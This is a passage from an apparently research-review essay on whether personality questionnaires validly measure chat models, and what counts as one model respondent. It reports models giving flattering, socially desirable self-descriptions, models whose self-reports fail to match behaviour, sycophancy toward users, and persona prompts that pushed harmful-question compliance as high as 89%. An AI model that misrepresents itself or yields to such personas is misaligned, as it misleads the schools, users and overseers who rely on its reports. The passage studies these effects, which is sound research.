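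In simulated conversations of up to 15 turns, the models stayed close to the assistant's position on the axis during coding and writing tasks, but drifted away when the simulated user described emotional problems or pressed them about their own nature. The user's latest message accounted for 53% to 77% of the variation in where the next reply fell. Questionnaire items about moods and inner life resemble the messages that caused drift, so the questionnaire itself might move a model away from the character the researcher wants to measure. A researcher testing an open model could check for this by recording the model's position on the axis during the test.

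The axis measures how assistant-like a reply is, which is much narrower than personality. The three models are also far smaller than the leading models of late 2026, and another language model judged which replies counted as role-play.

### Whether self-report is uninformative

The case against using a chat model's self-report at all runs as follows.

1. Post-training teaches the model to write what its assistant character would plausibly write.
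2. Its questionnaire answers are therefore answers that suit this character.
3. Very different underlying systems could produce the same character, and so the same answers.
4. The answers therefore can't tell us what the underlying system is like.
5. So the answers are uninformative.

The first two premises have good support, although response bias means that many answers don't fit any character. The third is plausible because a shoggoth that plays the assistant perfectly would give the same answers as an operating system that merely runs it. If the third premise is true, questionnaire answers can't show which of those two accounts is correct, and that is enough to support the fourth step.

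The fifth step goes too far because it depends on the assumption that only the underlying system is worth measuring. Most people who use a chatbot deal only with the assistant. A school choosing a chatbot as a tutor wants to know whether the assistant is patient, and would learn little from being told that the patience belongs to the character and not to the network. Marks and colleagues defend this interest in the assistant's traits. They think it is risky to attribute beliefs and goals to a network but reasonable to attribute them to the assistant, as readers do with characters in a novel, because the assistant's traits help predict what the chatbot will do.

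This reply justifies measuring the assistant, but it doesn't show that the assistant describes itself accurately. Uriah Heep, the scheming clerk in *David Copperfield*, constantly tells people he is humble. He would score high on a humility questionnaire, and the score would be wrong about Heep himself, whatever Dickens was like. Likewise, an assistant might call itself patient when it isn't, so the school would still need evidence of how it treats pupils.

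With that evidence, the reply supports claims about the deployed character, such as the claim that a particular version of a chatbot is agreeable or cautious with its usual system prompt and in the kind of conversation tested. It doesn't support claims about what the network would do in another role. The models that Lu and colleagues tested gave harmful answers to at most 4.5% of harmful questions asked plainly, but to between 65% and 89% when the prompt also assigned a persona likely to comply. A score from a short, neutral test also may not apply to the assistant late in an emotional conversation, when its character may have drifted.

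### Flattering answers

Socially desirable responding is the tendency to choose answers that make a good impression. In a Big Five test, this usually means higher scores on every trait except neuroticism. Balanced keying can separate a trait from a tendency to agree, but not from socially desirable responding.

The best-known early evidence is *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses*, by Salecha, Ireland and colleagues (2024). They gave GPT-4 and other models of the time a 100-item Big Five questionnaire and varied how many items appeared in one prompt. GPT-4's trait scores were fairly close to the midpoint when each prompt had one item, but all five shifted toward the socially desirable end when each prompt had twenty.

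| Trait | One item per prompt | Twenty items per prompt | Change in human standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 3.31 | 4.09 | 1.40 |
| Conscientiousness | 3.25 | 4.20 | 1.42 |
| Extraversion | 3.00 | 3.74 | 0.89 |
| Agreeableness | 3.64 | 4.41 | 1.20 |
| Neuroticism | 2.87 | 2.02 | 1.11 |

Salecha and colleagues think the models recognised that they were taking a personality test. Given five items, GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 could tell that they came from a personality survey more than 90% of the time. This evidence alone isn't conclusive, because a longer prompt also lets a model adjust its answers to fit one another. There is stronger evidence from telling GPT-4 that it was taking a Big Five survey and then asking a single question, which had about the same effect as asking five questions at once.

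A tendency to agree explains only part of the change. GPT-4's scores moved by 1.15 standard deviations when all the items were forward-keyed and by 0.54 when all were reverse-keyed. If agreement enlarged one change and reduced the other by the same amount, the part due to flattery is the average of the two, about 0.85. This estimate is rough because the researchers made the reverse-keyed items by adding negations, which may have other effects.

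### Comparing models with people who are told to fake

Psychologists study faking by giving people the same questionnaire under two sets of instructions, one to answer honestly and one to make the best possible impression. The second set raises scores by nearly half a standard deviation on average. Job applicants have a reason to make a good impression without being told to, and in a review of workplace personality measures, Salgado puts the inflation in applicants' scores at 0.38 standard deviations.

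GPT-4's average change of 1.20 was more than twice as large, without any instruction to fake. This doesn't show that models fake more than people do, because putting more questions in a prompt is a different intervention from telling someone to make a good impression.

Okada, Furukawa and Bunji (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs*, came closer to the human experiments. They gave nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic 50 personas with known Big Five profiles, and told each persona either to answer honestly or to make a really good impression. On ordinary rating scales, scores for all five traits were more flattering under the second instruction in all nine models, and all 45 differences were statistically significant.

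To reduce the effect, the researchers paired statements about different traits that two language models had rated as almost equally desirable. In one pair, the respondent has to say whether "Am the life of the party" or "Enjoy wild flights of fantasy" is more accurate. With 30 such pairs, only 4 of the 45 changes were still significant. The new format was somewhat worse at recovering the profiles that the researchers had assigned, possibly because 60 statements give 60 ratings but only 30 comparisons.

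Okada and colleagues describe the changes on the rating scales as similar in size to human ones, but warn that the human studies used different questionnaires and scoring. Their measure is also easy to misread:

d = average change / standard deviation of the changes

If all of a model's personas shift by nearly the same amount, d can be very large even when the shifts are small. For example, if scores rise by 0.3 on average and the rises have a standard deviation of 0.1, d is 3. With a standard deviation of 0.6, d would be only 0.5.

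Because each model was playing an assigned persona, the experiment shows that models can portray someone who is trying to impress, and that the answer format limits how far they can do so. It doesn't show how much the default assistant overstates its good qualities when nobody asks it to.

*Faking Good and Faking Bad in LLMs* (Popa, Cola and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models, including GPT-4.1 and Grok 4.3, on Machiavellianism, narcissism and psychopathy, using questions set in everyday situations. In the main experiment, the prompts described why the test was being given but didn't tell the models what impression to make. One prompt presented the test as part of selection for a job at a psychological treatment centre, and another as an evaluation for a court. Most models' scores on these traits fell when the situation rewarded a good impression and rose when it rewarded a bad one. The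 job setting generally had the larger effect. Telling the models outright to make a bad impression changed the scores much more than the situation alone.

Faking may do less damage to human tests than these shifts suggest. Salgado concludes that it has no effect on how well personality scores predict outcomes such as job performance. But in *Evaluating the Impact of Faking on the Criterion‐Related Validity of Personality Assessments*, Speer, Delacruz and colleagues compared 80 pairs of honest and motivated samples and found average differences of 0.05 or more in the correlations between traits and outcomes. Still, if most applicants exaggerate by a similar amount, their ranking changes little and an employer can use the scores.

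Putting more test items in each prompt shifts some models' scores more than others'. When Salecha and colleagues went from one item per prompt to ten, Llama 2's scores moved by 0.18 human standard deviations, Claude 3 Opus's by 0.62 and GPT-4's by 1.06. A ranking of these models could therefore depend on how many items are in each prompt.

The human experiments also have a clearer baseline. A person who answers honestly can draw on a life outside the test, and friends or colleagues can confirm some of it. For a model, the "honest" condition is just another prompt. In their baseline, Popa and colleagues told the models that their answers were private and that nobody would judge or score them, which is itself a cue about how to answer. Comparing a model's answers under two prompts shows how much they depend on the situation, but not which answers are accurate. If a developer has successfully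 trained the assistant to be patient and polite, a high agreeableness score is both flattering and correct. To check whether the score is correct, a researcher would have to see how the assistant treats a rude user.

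## Whether a model's answers predict its behaviour

Researchers can't screen out a single model's bad answers, and a response bias or a well-trained assistant character can pass checks of repeatability and internal consistency. Better evidence has to come from outside the questionnaire, most obviously from what the model does when it isn't asked to describe itself. This behaviour is easier to study in models than in people, because a researcher can test a model's responses to a thousand rude messages in an afternoon.

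### Predictive and ecological validity

Predictive validity is the degree to which test scores predict a separately measured outcome, such as a later choice. Ecological validity is the degree to which scores match behaviour in ordinary settings. If models with higher risk-taking scores turn over more cards in a gambling game, the test has some predictive validity. For the test to have ecological validity, those models would also have to favour risk more in normal use, for example by giving users riskier financial advice.

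Even for people, questionnaires predict single acts rather poorly. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (Kocielnik, Han and colleagues, 2026) cites human research in which broad personality traits rarely correlate with specific behaviours above .20, while stated intentions reach about .47. Squaring these correlations gives the share of variation in behaviour that each measure accounts for, which is 4% for traits and 22% for intentions. Intentions do better because they concern the act itself. A woman's extraversion score is a weak guide to whether she will go to a party on Friday, since she might be ill or dislike the host, but her answer when asked if she intends to go takes some of that into account.

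A Big Five score that barely predicts a model's behaviour in one task may therefore be predicting no worse than it would for a person. Small samples make this hard to judge. With 25 models and a correlation of .20, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −.21 to .55, which includes both no relationship and a strong one.

### Consistent profiles and unrelated behaviour

In *The Personality Illusion*, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) gave 12 chat models a Big Five questionnaire and another on self-regulation, then set them tasks adapted from psychology experiments. In a card game, the model was told that some of the 32 cards would lose it points, and it chose how many to turn over. To measure sycophancy, the tendency to go along with a user's opinion, the researchers asked the model to answer a moral dilemma, then showed it the same dilemma with a user arguing for the other side. Other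 tasks measured stereotyped associations and whether the model's stated confidence matched its accuracy.

Among the smaller models, post-training made questionnaire scores on most traits less variable, and self-regulation rose with conscientiousness and fell with neuroticism, as it does in people. But only about 24% of the links between traits and task behaviour were statistically significant, and 52% of those ran in the direction expected from human research, compared with 50% by chance. Qwen3 235B was the only model that did reliably better than chance.

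This result is weaker evidence than it seems, because Han and colleagues estimated the links separately for each model, across runs with different system prompts, temperatures and random seeds. As in the factor analysis of repeated GPT runs, the differences between one model's runs may be mostly error. If so, there was little real variation in agreeableness that could be linked to sycophancy. Han and colleagues' next experiment is more convincing because it changed the trait on purpose. When they told models to take on an agreeable persona, self-reported agreeableness rose sharply, but the effect on sycophancy was small and inconsistent.

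*Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (Jung, Lutz and colleagues, 2025) compared models with one another and used tasks closer to everyday requests. The researchers gave 17 models established tests of sexism, racism and moral values. For sexism, they had the models write reference letters for male and female candidates and counted words associated with gender stereotypes. For racism, they checked whether the models recommended better-off neighbourhoods to white users than to Black users with otherwise identical profiles. For moral values, they asked the models for advice on dilemmas such as whether to report an underperforming colleague.

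The tests correlated with each other much as they do in people. For example, models that scored higher on sexism tended to score higher on racism (a correlation of .47). But the correlations between test scores and behaviour were weakly positive at best, and for sexism and racism they were negative. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a low sexism score but filled its letters for women with words about warmth and generosity. Someone who used the test to choose the least sexist model could have ended up with one whose letters were among the most sexist.

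Unreliable scores can't fully explain this. Many models changed their answers when Jung and colleagues reversed the order of the options, but random error pulls correlations towards zero rather than making them negative. The researchers suggest that a blunt statement about women may trigger safety training that a request for a reference letter does not. If developers train some models more heavily to reject such statements without changing how they write letters, test scores can fail to predict behaviour. The study's measures of behaviour are also imperfect, since it used only one task for each topic and word lists are a crude measure of sexism.

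### How wording reveals what an item measures

A model may also answer consistently because it can tell what each item is about. Song, Choi and colleagues (2025) tested this with eight open models in *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior*. They compared the models' results on questionnaires about values and the Big Five with the probabilities the models assigned to realistic replies.

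The replies came from the Value Portrait dataset, which has 104 real requests for help or advice with five prewritten replies to each. People had rated how closely each reply matched their own thinking and had also completed short questionnaires. If a reply appealed more to people high in agreeableness, the dataset links it to agreeableness. For each request, the researchers averaged the log-probabilities of the replies linked to a trait, then averaged over requests:

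score(c) = mean over requests s of [mean over linked replies r of log P(r | s)]

Here c is the trait or value, and P(r | s) is the probability that the model would write reply r to request s. The method does not require the model to describe itself.

Long and short versions of the same questionnaire ranked a model's values and traits similarly, with average correlations of .74 for values and .77 for the Big Five. Questionnaire scores correlated much less with the probabilities a model gave to different replies, at only about .3 for values and .1 to .3 for the Big Five. In people, the questionnaires did help predict which replies they would identify with, even for participants whose data had not been used to link replies to traits. The two methods therefore share something in people that is mostly missing in models.

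The researchers then asked the models which trait or value each item measured. They scored the answers with F1, which penalises missed and false matches and has a maximum of 1. The models averaged .69 to .83 on the questionnaires but only .09 on the realistic replies. The word "forgiving" makes agreeableness easy to recognise in a Big Five item, but the trait is much harder to recognise in a reply about whether to bring a girlfriend to a weekly cinema trip with a friend.

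To test whether a model uses its ability to recognise a trait when it answers, Song and colleagues rewrote the items with fewer clues. For example, "Is talkative" became "keeps a conversation going long after others have run out of things to say". In the original Big Five questionnaire, the trait that an item belonged to explained 49% of the variation in a model's answers. In the rewritten version it explained 24%, compared with about 9% by chance. The drop for values, from 53% to 43%, was not statistically significant. The rewritten questionnaires also agreed somewhat better with the reply probabilities. Obvious wording therefore seems to produce some, but not all, of the consistency in Big Five answers.

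Reply probabilities also depend on style as well as content. A model might give a kind reply a low probability because its wording is too informal. The researchers mixed the five prewritten replies with ten that the model had written itself, and the most probable prewritten reply typically ranked fourth of the fifteen by probability. This suggests that the prewritten replies were plausible for the models, but not that their probabilities mainly reflect values or personality.

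Letting models write their own replies avoids this problem. Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, did this with 25 models and 2,262 situational judgment tests, which describe a situation and two possible actions. They reworded questionnaire statements about empathy, emotion regulation, assertiveness and impulsiveness to describe the advice a chatbot might give. They then based several scenarios on each statement, in which a user asks what to do. Another model classified each reply by the action it recommended.

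Self-reported values were again poor predictors. Models often endorsed thinking before acting, then recommended impulsive actions. Mismatched topics are a less likely explanation here, because each scenario was based on a particular questionnaire statement. Even when human participants were evenly divided over a scenario, a model's repeated replies agreed more than 90% of the time on average, so the advice wasn't simply random. But agreement within one scenario doesn't show that a model is impulsive or cautious across scenarios. The instructions also told the models to recommend a single action, which may have removed some of their usual hedging.

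### A questionnaire written for models

These tests all measure human traits, so models might still describe themselves accurately if asked about tendencies specific to models. Juan Manuel Contreras tested this in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (June 2026).

Contreras wrote 300 items about behaviour that is known to vary between chatbots, including refusing harmless requests, agreeing with users and adding unrequested detail. One item reads "I provide more context and background than the user explicitly asked for". He gave each item to each of 25 models from 17 developers 30 times, always in a fresh context. The five resulting factors were responsiveness (adapting to and engaging with the user), deference (staying within the request and withholding judgement), guardedness (caution and refusal), boldness (originality and strong opinions)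 and verbosity (disclaimers, preambles and offers of further help). Internal consistency, measured by Cronbach's alpha, was at least .93 for each factor. Scores were also highly repeatable, with a correlation of .965 or higher between two halves of the runs.

He then collected 2,500 replies to 20 ordinary user requests that left room for the relevant behaviour without requiring it. For example, a model could express strong opinions when asked for restaurant recommendations. A group of 151 people rated 300 of the replies on all five factors. Three judge models (Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) rated all 2,500, except that none rated replies from its own developer's models. The table shows how the measures correlated across the 25 models.

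| Factor | Self-report and people | Self-report and judge models | People and judge models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | .18 | .53 | .59 |
| Deference | −.10 | .14 | .25 |
| Guardedness | −.14 | −.11 | .63 |
| Boldness | .10 | −.11 | .55 |
| Verbosity | .40 | .20 | .53 |
| Mean | .09 | .13 | .51 |

People and judge models broadly agreed about how the chatbots behaved, but the chatbots' descriptions of themselves were almost unrelated to what people saw (average correlation .09, confidence interval −.07 to .18).

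Noise in the human ratings could hide a real relationship by lowering the correlations. Ratings of guardedness were the most reliable of the five, at .62, so even a perfect questionnaire could correlate with them at no more than √.62, or about .79. But self-reported guardedness correlated with them at −.14. People could see that some models were more guarded than others, and the models' own answers didn't reflect this. Llama 4 Maverick's answers put it slightly below average in guardedness, while people rated it far above average.

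Verbosity is a partial exception. Human ratings of it had a reliability of only .31, which limits their correlation with self-reports to about .56. The observed correlation was .40, or 71% of that ceiling, but its confidence interval includes zero. Self-reported verbosity also barely correlated with the number of words a model wrote (.12). It may reflect unrequested extras, such as offers of further help (.35), more than length.

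These results weaken the claim that the tests fail to predict models' behaviour only because they measure human traits. Contreras changed what the items were about but kept the usual five-point rating scale. If the wrong traits had been the main obstacle, the correlations with behaviour should have risen clearly, but for four of the five factors they stayed near zero. The human yardstick of .20 for single acts is also lenient here, because the human raters' score for each model combined several replies and typically 37 individual judgements.

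But the rating scale could still be at fault. Contreras also wrote 60 items that described a scenario and offered four possible responses. These items and the direct statements ranked the models in unrelated orders on the same tendencies, with an average correlation of −.07. Models may answer survey questions in a way that doesn't carry over to conversation, or even to another kind of survey question. Response bias also remains possible for boldness and verbosity, since few of their reverse-keyed items were kept. The sample was also small, at 25 models. Contreras estimates that a study would need about 50 to have an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of .40.

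### When answers and behaviour do match

The strongest evidence for self-report comes from Kocielnik and colleagues, several of whom had also worked on *The Personality Illusion*. They suspected that the earlier study's questions were too broad and too far separated from the behaviour. They therefore used the theory of planned behaviour, in which attitudes, social pressure and a sense of control shape a person's intention to do something, and the intention predicts whether they do it. One item is "When making risky decisions in this card game, I intend to flip cards carefully", whereas the corresponding Big Five item would only be about whether the respondent is cautious.

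Researchers gave 11 models a questionnaire and then a task in the same conversation, without telling them to be consistent. Each model did this under 54 conditions, which varied the temperature, the random seed, the system prompt and which of two opposite policies the questionnaire described, such as avoiding losses or seeking gains. On honesty, sycophancy and risk-taking, the average correlation between answers and behaviour was .40, within the range found between people's intentions and their behaviour. With Big Five personality questions instead, the best correlations on the same tasks were .06 and .07, and none differed reliably from zero.

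The average of .40 leaves out a fourth task, on implicit bias, in which models that reported a stronger intention to avoid stereotypes produced more of them. The researchers had expected that intentions would not predict behaviour on this task, because the theory covers deliberate behaviour. Including the task lowers the average to .25.

They then repeated the experiment with the questionnaire and the task in separate conversations.

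| Task | Same conversation | Separate conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Honesty | .67 | .53 |
| Sycophancy | .47 | −.07 |
| Risk-taking | .22 | .12 |
| Implicit bias | −.59 | −.66 |

The link between answers and behaviour disappeared for sycophancy. If a model has just rated a policy of holding to its own judgement, that text is still in its context when a user disagrees with it, which makes a reply consistent with the text more likely. Without that text, the reply may change. Similarly, a person who writes "I will not have dessert" on a card and reads it at the table may well skip dessert, but this is poor evidence of what she does without the card.

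Models' behaviour changed more between the two setups than their questionnaire answers did, because the questionnaire had been influencing the behaviour it was supposed to predict. Their answers about sycophancy were fairly similar in the two setups, with a correlation of .59. Their behaviour was uncorrelated on average (−.02), and for Qwen3 235B it was almost perfectly reversed (−.96).

Honesty is the best candidate for a disposition that extends beyond the text in front of the model. The honesty task measured how a model adjusted its confidence, and most of the link between answers and behaviour remained when the two were separated. The researchers call this result provisional because they could not run one of their checks for response style with that task's two policies. When all the tasks were pooled, only Claude 4.5 Haiku and Llama 3.3 70B kept a clearly positive correlation.

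Persona prompts did not restore the lost links between self-report and behaviour. They usually made a model's self-reports more consistent between conversations, but its behaviour didn't change to match. Song and colleagues found something similar when they told models to answer as, for example, an 80-year-old or a left-wing voter. Questionnaire answers shifted much as they differ between real groups of people, while reply probabilities shifted in unrelated directions. Personas can still affect behaviour, and Lu and colleagues found that some made models far more willing to answer harmful questions, but a persona doesn't reliably change self-report and behaviour together.

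The comparison with human intentions also needs care, because the human figure of .47 reflects differences in behaviour between people with stronger and weaker intentions, whereas Kocielnik and colleagues correlated answers with behaviour across runs of a single model. Suppose one model always reports a low appetite for risk and turns over about 10 cards, and another always reports a high appetite and turns over about 20. The questionnaire distinguishes the two models perfectly, but within each model the correlation is zero or undefined. The reverse can happen too, if a system prompt shifts a model's answers and behaviour together but the models don't differ from one another. So the .40 from this study and the .09 from Contreras don't contradict each other, and we can't infer either from the other.

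### What a fair test requires

Suppose a school wants to know whether a short questionnaire can help it choose a patient chatbot tutor. The items should describe the behaviour the school cares about, such as explaining a step again after a pupil has made the same mistake three times. A general agreeableness score would be a weak predictor of that behaviour even for human tutors. The items should also avoid the word "patient" and similar clues, because a model that recognises the trait can give the answer that suits a good tutor. These two aims conflict, because the more exactly an item describes good teaching, the easier the flattering answer is to recognise.

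The questionnaire and the tutoring should take place in separate conversations, with the system prompt that the school will use. It would also help to run some tutoring sessions straight after the questionnaire, in the same conversation. If the tutor is more patient in those sessions, the questionnaire is changing its behaviour, and researchers should not count a match between its answers and its behaviour there as a successful prediction.

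Someone then has to judge how patient the tutor was. Using only other language models as judges is cheap but risky, as Contreras's results for responsiveness show. Self-reports correlated with the judge models' ratings at .53 and with people's at only .18, so a researcher without human raters would have concluded that the questionnaire worked fairly well. The difference between the two correlations remained after he controlled for length, formatting and exclamation marks. But it was only just significant (p = .042), in a single test with no correction for multiple comparisons, so it is more a warning than an established effect. Adding more judge models might not help if they all rate answers by the same standard of how a good assistant sounds.

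Teachers could instead rate a sample of the sessions without knowing which tutor produced them or how it had scored. If the judge models' ratings of patience match the teachers', the models can rate the rest. Judge models need less checking on narrower tasks. In the study by Taubenfeld and colleagues, the judge only had to decide which of two actions a reply recommended, and it matched the researchers' labels in all 100 cases they reviewed.

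Counting words avoids judges, but the counts need checking too. Contreras measured guardedness by counting phrases associated with refusal. Models that used more of these phrases seemed less guarded to people (−.42), so he didn't interpret that measure.

A school choosing between AI tutors needs evidence that questionnaire scores predict patience across many different models, because a correlation across one model's runs can't show which model is more patient. If the scores did predict patience, the school could use the questionnaire to screen new tutors without watching hours of lessons. It would have to recheck the correlation from time to time, because a developer can train a model to describe itself as more patient without changing how it treats a pupil who keeps getting the answer wrong.

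## Treating a model as one individual

A school comparing chatbot tutors needs one patience score per tutor, and a researcher comparing 25 language models needs one score per model. Both treat each model as a single respondent. This is the usual practice, though researchers rarely argue for it.

### The case for one score per model

A developer trains one set of weights (the network's learned numbers), releases it under one name and takes responsibility for how it behaves. Some developers also publish a specification of the values and personality they want the model to have, and use post-training to build that one default character. If the model is rude, the developer can retrain it, and the change reaches every user. A score for the whole model therefore describes something that a customer can choose and a developer can correct.

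Meyer and colleagues treated each of their 56 models as one respondent "in its default state", because they consider a deployed model's default behaviour the most relevant to how it is used. They counted the 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1 as two respondents, since the two were trained separately. They acknowledge that nobody has settled what an individual model is.

Their justification depends on each model having one default state. But they told each model in the system message to act as a respondent, whereas a chatbot app runs the same weights with its own system prompt. The model could answer differently under the two prompts, and it isn't obvious that the respondent prompt produces the default state.

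Jung and colleagues explicitly treat a model as an individual, mainly to stay consistent with how others use these tests. They ran each model five times with different random seeds and averaged the results. They did not calculate Cronbach's alpha or run a factor analysis, because both require a proper sample of individuals and it is unclear what a proper sample of language models would be. They did correlate scores across their models, which is reasonable as a description of those models, but extending the result to language models in general would require such a sample.

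### What the individual could be

Many questionnaire items are implicitly in the first person, so it matters what "I" refers to when a chatbot agrees with one. In *Palatable Conceptions of Disembodied Being* (2025), Murray Shanahan lists several possibilities, including the underlying model, all its copies running at the same time, the copy serving one user, and the model together with the saved state of one conversation. Philosophers usually want to know which of these, if any, could have a mind, but a tester only needs to know which answers to group as one respondent's, and that question applies even to a system with no mind.

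The hardware is a poor candidate for the individual. Beckmann and Butlin (2026) point out in *Where is the Mind?* that one conversation can move between servers in different states, while a single chip handles many conversations at once. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) adds that AI systems can be cloned or forked (copied and then developed separately), which makes individuals hard to count.

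The weights are a more natural choice. Two researchers who download the same file and test it have tested the same respondent. But the philosopher David Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, argues that users are not talking to the abstract model. Beckmann and Butlin report three of his reasons: a model is an abstract object that might never run, it doesn't change during a conversation, and it behaves very differently in different contexts. The first two hardly matter to a tester, who can run the model and may prefer that it stays fixed, but the third is a serious problem because an average over very different behaviours may describe none of them.

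Outsiders can't inspect a proprietary model's weights, so they have to identify it by a name and a date. Meyer and colleagues gave their ten proprietary models the personality questionnaire on 15 April 2026 and the risk tasks on 27 May. Combining the two sets of results into one profile assumes that no developer changed a model in between. A dated version can also be retired, as the preview identifier for the panel's Gemini model has been, so later researchers may be unable to retest that model.

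The individual being tested could also be a product, including its system prompt. One company might build both a tutor and a sales assistant on the same weights, and tell the first to be patient and the second to close the sale quickly. A school would want a score for the tutor alone. But a product can also send some questions to a standard model and others to a reasoning model, so its answers to a single test could come from two sets of weights.

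Chalmers favours a smaller candidate, a virtual entity tied to the memory of one conversation. Beckmann and Butlin defend a similar one, the model as it runs in a single conversation. They point out that the network stores intermediate results for each token and can use them when it processes later tokens. By the 101st token, Llama 3 70B has 8 × 80 × 100, or 64,000, separate links to earlier positions. These links can carry something like a plan. When Claude had to rhyme with a line ending in "grab it", an internal feature for "rabbit" became active before Claude started writing the next line, and it influenced the words leading up to the rhyme.

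None of this passes from one conversation to another. If the conversation is the respondent, a researcher who gives 300 items in 300 fresh contexts has tested 300 respondents, each of whom answered one question. Giving all the items in one conversation would test a single respondent, but earlier answers would influence later ones. Beckmann and Butlin report that Jonathan Birch thinks successive computational steps have too little psychological connection for anything to persist even through one conversation. On his view, even one-digit answers within the same conversation would come from different respondents, because each answer usually takes a single step.

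A researcher can still reasonably combine the answers from the 300 conversations to describe how the model's weights respond under the system prompt, because every conversation used the same weights and prompt. But the researcher can't reasonably use the combined answers to describe someone who took part in a particular conversation.

The last candidate is a character. Beckmann and Butlin suggest that one mind might consist of the mechanisms in a model that produce a persona, wherever that persona appears. An assistant that answers 300 items in separate conversations would then be one respondent, because its dispositions are the same in each conversation even though it doesn't remember the others. If a user gets the model to adopt a different persona halfway through a conversation, the respondent would change.

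Counting each persona as a respondent requires personas to be distinct. If they have no clear boundaries, the number of respondents depends on where a researcher draws the lines. Beckmann and Butlin think the evidence for distinct personas is partial, and strongest for the assistant. A second candidate is a malicious persona, since training models on bad medical advice and training them on dangerous extreme sports produced very similar internal changes. They also note that if post-training made every persona except the assistant inaccessible, each model would have only one character. Treating the model as one respondent would then be right on this view too.

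A character may also depend on the conversation it appears in. In a preliminary experiment, Beckmann and Butlin used a conversation in which Qwen 3 32B had drifted into claiming to be conscious. They shifted the stored results for its earlier replies by about 15% along the assistant axis, without changing the visible text. When they asked "who are you?" ten times, the model always called itself a "ghost in the machine" without the edit and a "language model" with it. A test in fresh contexts could miss such a character because it removes this stored history.

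### Two test cases

Suppose a chat model gives the party item a 5 in a conversation about planning a wedding and a 1 in a conversation about a user's shyness. Suppose also that two companies adapt the same open model, and their versions give identical answers to all fifty IPIP items. In each case, the number of respondents depends on what the researcher counts as one individual.

| Candidate | Opposite answers in two conversations | Identical answers from two related models |
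|---|---|---|
| Weights | One respondent whose answers vary | Two respondents who agree |
| Dated version | One, unless the developer changed the model in between | Two respondents who agree |
| Product with its system prompt | One if both conversations used the same product | Two respondents who agree |
| Conversation | Two respondents who disagree | At least two respondents who agree |
| Character | One if the same character answered both times | Two, unless different models can share a character |

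The first case isn't a decisive objection to using the weights, because people also answer differently on different days. Beckmann and Butlin make a similar point about beliefs. If two users tell the same persona incompatible things about a recent event, it may come to believe both, one in each conversation. They consider this no stranger than a person believing different things at different times. For a tester choosing between models, such variation is error, and it matters only if it is large compared with the differences between the models.

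If each conversation counts as a separate respondent, a model that gives opposite answers in every new conversation is a series of respondents who disagree, so those answers can't count as a contradiction. A researcher who wants to know how consistent a model is therefore needs to treat more than one conversation as the same respondent.

In the second case, identical answers don't show that two models are the same individual. The five models in Meyer and colleagues' panel that each answered all 300 items with a single number came from five developers. Any two that chose the same number would have had identical answer sheets without being versions of the same model. But if two models agree because they share an ancestor, the second adds very little evidence about how language models answer in general, so a panel can have more respondents than independent sources of evidence.

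### Whether an assigned character stays the same across tasks

If a character is the respondent, it should be recognisable in different kinds of writing. *Are Economists Always More Introverted?* (Reusens, Baesens and Jurgens, 2025) tested this by giving five open models from the Qwen, Mistral and Llama families personas defined by happiness, occupation, political position or personality. The models, in each persona, answered survey questions one at a time, wrote an 800-word personal story, composed Facebook updates, answered single open questions and took part in short chats. The researchers scored the surveys with the usual scoring keys and had GPT-4o judge which traits the other texts expressed.

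They measured consistency with normalised entropy:

H = −Σ P(x) log P(x) / log k

P(x) is the proportion of responses with label x, and k is the number of possible labels. H is 0 if every response gets the same label and 1 if all labels are equally common. If nine of ten responses sound happy and one sounds sad, H is already about 0.47.

Llama-3.3 70B averaged 0.07 for happiness when its persona was happy or sad. With personas of the matching kind, it averaged 0.23 for occupation, 0.27 for personality and 0.40 for politics. The models were more consistent in surveys, essays and social media posts than in answers to open questions. In both kinds of chat, consistency did not differ significantly between the traits the researchers had assigned and those they hadn't. A persona's consistency in one type of task was a poor predictor of its consistency in most others.

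These figures don't show directly whether the same character appears in every task, because Reusens and colleagues calculated entropy within each task before averaging. A persona that was introverted in every survey and extraverted in every essay would get a perfect score of 0 on both. High entropy can also mislead, because the researchers counted neutral responses as inconsistent, even though a reply about favourite music may be politically neutral without contradicting the persona.

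Qwen-2.5 32B, whose results were fairly typical of the five models, generally expressed the traits it was given but had trouble being antagonistic or careless. When the persona did not specify a trait, the model tended to sound happy, agreeable, conscientious and open. This somewhat supports the idea that a model has a default character that appears across tasks. But if other models have much the same default, it does little to help a tester tell them apart. A persona's survey score also shouldn't be used as a substitute for testing its behaviour in conversation, where these models expressed their assigned traits least reliably.

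### Why a panel is not a random sample

A single model shows no variation between respondents, so researchers assemble panels of models. The formulas they borrow from human psychology usually assume that respondents are independent. Models in a panel often aren't, because developers release several sizes and versions of one model, adapt each other's open models and train on much of the same web text. Jung and colleagues' panel of 17 models included five versions of Qwen, four of Gemma and three of Llama.

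Suppose a panel has 50 models in ten families of five, and the scores of models in the same family correlate at 0.6. For estimating the average score, the panel is worth only

50 / (1 + (5 − 1) × 0.6) ≈ 15

independent models. If scores have a standard deviation of 0.5, the standard error of the average is about 0.13, not the 0.07 that a researcher would get by treating all 50 as independent. The loss is smaller for a correlation between two measures. If both run in families this strongly, the panel is worth roughly 20 independent models. Contreras's estimate that a study needs about 50 models to have a good chance of detecting a correlation of .40 is therefore optimistic if many of the models are related.

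Models in a panel can also differ in size, and these differences may create a correlation between two measures that have no direct connection. In Jung and colleagues' study, larger models within a family tended to show more racial bias in their housing recommendations but score lower on the racism test. The negative correlation across the panel may therefore partly reflect how size affects each measure separately.

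### Patterns between models and within one

A correlation across models can disappear within each model, as with the two models that always turned over about 10 and about 20 cards respectively. It can also reverse, as in another invented example where three models each take a test of extraversion and agreeableness in two conversations. Each cell gives the extraversion score first and the agreeableness score second.

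| Model | First conversation | Second conversation | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.8, 2.2 | 2.2, 1.8 | 2.0, 2.0 |
| B | 2.8, 3.2 | 3.2, 2.8 | 3.0, 3.0 |
| C | 3.8, 4.2 | 4.2, 3.8 | 4.0, 4.0 |

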